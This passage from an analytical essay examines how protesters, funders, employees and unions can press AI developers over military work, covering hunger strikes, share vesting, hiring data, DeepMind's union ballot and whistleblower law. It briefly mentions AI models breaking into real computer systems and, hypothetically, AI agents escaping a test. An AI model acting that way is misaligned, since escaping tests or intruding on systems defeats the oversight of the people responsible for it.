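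OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, so public shareholders wouldn't gain control either if OpenAI listed its shares. But the foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in the company, and with a daily share price, the foundation's directors would see at once how much a delayed model had cost it.

### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a halt to the most powerful AI systems. In June 2025 it demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking an international safety commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British members of parliament later signed a letter making a similar complaint. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Like The Guardian's report on Azure, the protest concerned a specific promise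 that outsiders could check, which probably made it easier for politicians to support.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside DeepMind. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies did too. Both men ended their strikes without getting what they asked for.

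A year later Hassabis supported Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, which is close to what Trazzi had requested. But by then models had broken into real computer systems and AI was advancing faster, so he had stronger reasons to change his position than a protest from the year before. Hunger strikers risk their own health, but managers who ignore them lose no staff, revenue or votes. The strikers mainly need reporters to keep coming and employees to stop and talk on their way into work.

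Campaigners have also collected pledges and signatures. More than 100,000 people signed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. None of the leading developers stopped work because of it. Signing a statement takes almost no effort and puts no direct financial pressure on developers, unlike the QuitGPT boycott, in which users took at least some revenue away from OpenAI by cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions.

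### Who can withhold support from a charity?

A charity has no shares for investors to sell, so its critics have to persuade its donors, grantmakers and research collaborators. These supporters can do more damage than shareholders can. When an ethical investor sells a company's shares, someone else buys them in the hope of profit. Donors receive no profit, so a charity that loses a gift may find nobody to replace it.

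Activists might need to persuade very few people to put pressure on Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised $152 million for its work on open AI models. If critics persuaded either of them to withdraw, Ai2's managers would notice much sooner than Microsoft's would notice a sale of its shares. But both funders have interests of their own, and could just as easily press Ai2 to do something its critics oppose, as conservative donors did at Stanford in 1970.

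Universities can value academic ties even more than money, which helps explain why KAIST replied quickly to the 2018 boycott. A commercial laboratory could more easily do without visiting professors, although it also wants its researchers to publish and attend conferences.

None of this gives critics much power over the OpenAI Foundation. It doesn't need new donations while it holds a valuable stake in OpenAI, so a threat to stop giving would have little effect.

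## How much leverage does the market for AI talent give employees?

Every AI developer needs skilled staff, whatever its legal form, so employees can always threaten to leave. That threat is strongest when they are hard to replace, enough of them would leave together, a rival is ready to hire them, and they would lose little money by going. OpenAI's staff met all four conditions in November 2023, once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone. Employees who object to a contract usually meet only one or two.

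### Scarce researchers and replaceable engineers

In the Larkfield example, replacing an engineer cost $300,000. Companies pay far more for a few researchers. In 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license technology from the start-up Character.AI and bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026), which relays a Business Insider article. The deal also included the technology and other staff, so the sum overstates what Shazeer alone was worth to Google. But even a tenth of it would cover replacing 900 engineers at $300,000 each.

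Investors also notice when such people leave. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) reports that Alphabet's market value fell by more than a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) during trading after Jeff Dean announced in August 2026 that he was leaving with three other researchers to found Discovery Loop. Other news may have contributed to the fall. Google tried to persuade the four researchers to stay, but they said that changing anything fundamental in a large company meant overcoming a lot of inertia.

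This supports Alex Turner's view that Google would listen to one irreplaceable person before it listened to 100 ordinary research engineers. But the people with the most leverage may not share the protesters' aims. Dean and Shazeer both left Google in 2026 without publicly linking their departures to its military work. Senior people have been more willing to press their employers on other issues. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers at the leading companies as leading a revolt.

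### How shares keep people in their jobs

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, which employees earn gradually, or "vest", over several years. Many companies also set a cliff, a first date before which nothing vests. Suppose an engineer gets $4 million of shares over four years, with a cliff after the first year:

| When the engineer leaves | What she keeps | What she gives up |
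|---|---|---|
| After 11 months | Nothing | $4 million |
| After two years | $2 million | $2 million |
| After two years, if the share price has tripled | $6 million | $6 million |

The better a company does, the more money an employee with unvested shares gives up by resigning over its conduct. A rival can make up for this loss by offering new shares of equal value, so vesting deters people who want to leave the industry more than people who want to join a competitor. Jacob Coxon had no such offer to make up for the Anthropic shares he lost.

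The Wall Street Journal calculated in December 2025 that OpenAI was paying its staff an average of about $1.5 million each in stock that year. It also reported that OpenAI was abolishing its six-month vesting cliff, the period new employees had to work before any of their stock vested. OpenAI presumably did this to attract recruits, but it also meant that new employees would lose less stock if they resigned early. Meta made a few researchers much bigger offers in the summer of 2025. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't match them because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

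Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. Employees have a reason to keep quiet before such a sale or a stock-market listing, since a scandal could lower the price or delay the deal. After a listing, the effect can reverse. Employees usually have to wait some months before selling, but they keep vested shares if they resign, and someone who has just sold $5 million of stock can afford a year without a job. Anthropic's staff may be freer to leave in 2027 than they were before its shares began trading.

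A listing can also attract people who care less about the mission. Axios reported that Amodei worried in August that recruits were coming to Anthropic for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers asked candidates a blunt question about money. By late November the company was worth about $1 trillion, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described tension between its early believers and people hoping to profit from the listing. An employee who joined for the shares is unlikely to give them up over a Pentagon contract.

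A charity has no shares to offer, so it has fewer financial means of keeping employees who object to its decisions. For example, a researcher might earn $300,000 at a charity when a company would pay her the same salary plus $1.5 million a year in stock. She gives up that stock every year she stays, presumably because she values the work. If the charity takes on a contract she finds shameful, she loses no salary by leaving and gains the stock. Her managers can't use unvested shares to keep her, and few charities could afford a bonus big enough to change her mind.

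A threat to leave a charity should be easier to believe than the same threat at a company, because charity staff have no equity to lose. The charity may also struggle to find a replacement who will accept its pay. But its staff probably share its aims, so they may seldom need to make the threat. OpenAI isn't a good test of this, because it gave employees a financial stake in its for-profit arm while the charity still controlled it, so they had the same financial reason to stay as employees of a start-up.

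### Did people move after the Pentagon agreements?

Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, has compared how many researchers and advanced engineers each developer hires for every one it loses. Fortune (2026) published its figures in August:

| Developer | Hires per departure | Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past year who went there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 14% |
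| Meta | 3 (2025) | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | – |

These ratios make a fast-growing company look better at keeping people than it is. A laboratory with 1,000 staff that hires 990 people and loses 45 has a ratio of 22. One with 5,000 staff that hires 450 and loses 225 has a ratio of 2, even though it lost the same share of its staff, 4.5%. Retention rates are a fairer comparison, though the best public ones are from 2025, when the investment firm SignalFire (2025) published them in its yearly report on technology hiring. Among people hired in the previous two years, Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, according to Fortune (2025). DeepMind had therefore kept almost as large a share of its recent hires as Anthropic.

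Engineers were already leaving DeepMind for Anthropic before the two companies gave the Pentagon opposite answers, so those answers are unlikely to explain the trend. SignalFire found in 2025 that almost 11 engineers went from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, the ratio was eight to one in Anthropic's favor. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures had also been falling since 2023, when it was about 12.

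Where people went doesn't fit well with the idea that they left in protest either. Meta and OpenAI both allow military work, and together they took 35% of the people who left DeepMind, more than Anthropic did. Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic within a week of each other in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). If Shazeer had been reacting to Google's Pentagon agreement, OpenAI would have been an odd choice.

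Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* reports that former DeepMind staff blame departures on the company's growing focus on commercial products and its tighter rules on publishing research. Business Insider thought money was the simplest explanation. But even generous share grants don't guarantee loyalty. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year.

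Some people left over military work, including Caitlin Kalinowski at OpenAI and the three who resigned publicly from Google. Others may have left quietly. A better test would compare departures in the months before and after each agreement, and check whether people who signed the protest letters left more often than colleagues in similar jobs. Google could do this with its own records, but outsiders can only say that no exodus was large enough to stand out.

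### Layoffs and automation

While developers compete for a few researchers, many other technology workers have been losing their jobs. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks layoffs in the industry, counted about 165,000 in 2022 and more than 260,000 in 2023, and the cuts have continued since. An engineer who expects a long job search risks more by annoying her employer.

Google's staff now organise in larger numbers over job security than over weapons. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) reported that more than 4,500 of them asked for protection against layoffs in July 2026. That is over four times as many as signed the letter against the Pentagon agreement. They wanted Google to offer voluntary departures before dismissing anyone, and nearly a hundred people rallied outside its headquarters, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026).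 Fear of retaliation therefore can't fully explain why so few signed the Pentagon letter in April, though asking for severance pay is safer than attacking a government contract.

AI is weakening the bargaining position of ordinary engineers. It writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. If AI could do half the work of the 30 engineers who threaten to leave Larkfield, their departure would cost the company $4.5 million instead of $9 million. Resisting them would then cost $10.5 million in total, less than the $14 million cost of withdrawing from the police contract, so Larkfield would keep the contract.

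The effect on the best researchers' leverage is less clear. A researcher who can direct hundreds of AI agents may become more valuable, and her departure would then do more harm to the company. But if AI learns to choose promising experiments as well as run them, she too will lose her leverage. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that union supporters at DeepMind say they want to organise now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable.

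### What AI workers think of military work

Letters show that some employees object, but surveys are a better guide to how many. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the US for a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Most were positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, and only about a quarter were negative. Respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. The report's title quotes one person who looked forward to "cool projects" and another who didn't want to help "the murderous American war machine".

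The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published a larger survey in 2022 of software engineers at three big Silicon Valley companies, graduates of leading computer science departments and employees of defence contractors. RAND asked them how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. The Silicon Valley engineers accepted many of these uses, but about a third were uncomfortable with those that involved lethal force.

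People answer differently when asked about autonomous weapons than when asked about military work in general. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and reported in 2021 that a majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. A campaigner could accurately cite the answers on autonomous weapons, while a Pentagon recruiter could just as accurately cite those on military work in general.

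All three surveys relied on people who chose to reply, and all came before ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the 2026 agreements. Developers have hired thousands of people since. No newer public survey appears to cover the views of a representative sample of staff at the leading laboratories on classified work or "any lawful use" terms.

If RAND's result held for all of Google's roughly 180,000 employees, about 60,000 would be uncomfortable with lethal uses, and only one in 60 of those signed the April letter. But about 120,000 would not be, so the signatories couldn't claim to speak for the workforce. A petition limited to autonomous weapons would have a better claim to majority support than the April letter, which opposed all classified work.

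### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London want to negotiate with Google through a union instead of sending another letter. They began organising in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, they want Google to end military use of its AI, restore the pledge and create an independent ethics body. They also want individuals to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds.

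The campaign has moved through several stages this year:

- **Early May:** Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. This was a vote of people who had already joined the union, as Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) makes clear, so it doesn't show what most DeepMind staff wanted.
- **20 May:** Google said it had refused to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, voluntarily. It agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters (2026) reported.
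- **12 November:** After the talks failed, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.
- **1 December:** Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon. There is still no public date for a ballot.

John Chadfield of the CWU said managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and those who didn't.

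The proposed group has about 1,000 workers by WIRED's count and 1,200 by Steinhorn's. The committee can accept the application only if at least 10% of them belong to the unions. If more than half do, the committee can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the unions need a majority of the votes cast. Until April 2026 they also needed support from 40% of the whole group, but Parliament removed that requirement, according to the British government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

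The change could decide the result. If 400 of 1,000 employees vote, 201 votes are now enough to win, whereas under the old rule the unions would have needed all 400. Organisers still hope more than half the staff will vote, since Google could more easily dismiss the demands of a union that only a fifth of its staff had voted for. If the unions lose, they can't apply again for the same group for three years.

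A new British law has also made it easier for unions to recruit members. After the law gave unions a right of access, Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

A nonprofit hasn't necessarily been easier to organise. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, who belong to the same branch of the CWU, also ended up at the Central Arbitration Committee this autumn. They and the company that formally employs them couldn't agree on whether the union should represent managers, according to the union's own account, Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because that dispute was about which staff the union would represent, while DeepMind's staff are still trying to win recognition.

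### Can a union bargain over the ethics of contracts?

Winning the ballot wouldn't force Google to negotiate about the Pentagon, because the government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. Google has relied on this limit from the start. *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reported that in May Google described the request it was refusing as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday".

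The two sides may lawfully bargain over anything else if they both agree to, including which customers Google serves, but it is unclear why Google would. Courts have read the three compulsory subjects fairly broadly. In 2017 the Court of Appeal sided with a pilots' union in a dispute with the airline Jet2 over rosters, as Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd [2017] EWCA Civ 20* summarises. But a roster determines when a pilot works, and treating the choice of a military customer as a matter of hours or pay would require a much broader reading.

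Employees have better prospects of winning the right to refuse a project than of getting contracts cancelled. British unions can lawfully strike over terms of employment and how work is divided among staff, but not over a purely political disagreement. An engineer's right to turn down weapons work is arguably a term of employment, though no court appears to have tested this for AI work. Even if Google granted this right, managers could give the project to someone else, so the military would notice only if too few people were willing to do it.

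A union's main advantage is that it can solve the coordination problem. Sofia Liguori, who worked on the campaign before she resigned from DeepMind, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that developers "cannot afford strikes". If 500 people stopped work together, none of them would have to give up their job or unvested shares, and Google would need to satisfy them as a group. London is also a good place to try this because DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and its managers worry about losing people.

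Leaving for a competitor is harder in Britain than in California, because British courts sometimes enforce noncompete clauses and California doesn't. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was keeping some departing employees out of rival companies for up to a year, while still paying them. Such clauses weaken the threat to resign and make collective action inside the company more valuable.

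### What protects an employee who speaks out?

DeepMind's contracts also restricted what people could say. Liguori revealed that hers banned her for life from criticising the company. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that staff in London were increasingly frustrated with such legally binding limits. Publicity worked here, as it had against OpenAI's exit agreements, though Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the company was still considering how to amend existing contracts.

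In the US, employers can generally dismiss staff for protesting against a lawful contract. California's SB 53 offers a narrow protection, barring developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. An employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

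The law has several gaps:

- **Who it covers:** Its special protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. A sales engineer who sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected illegal conduct. Contractors are left out.
- **What counts as a danger:** A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.
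- **Whom they can tell:** It doesn't protect someone who goes to a reporter, although press coverage has been among the most effective kinds of pressure on developers.

For example, SB 53 would probably protect an OpenAI safety tester who told the attorney general that managers had ignored AI agents escaping from a test. But it almost certainly wouldn't protect a Google engineer who revealed that the Pentagon was lawfully using Gemini to choose targets with little human review.

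The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department didn't decide in time. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make them give up these rights. The bill protects reports to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to the press. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

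British law is broader in that it can protect a worker in any job who reports a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is abroad. A contract can't take that right away. The law protects workers who go to the press only under much stricter conditions, and never if the disclosure is itself a crime, as it often is with military secrets. An engineer whose only complaint is that a lawful contract is morally wrong has little protection in either country, beyond how hard she would be to replace.
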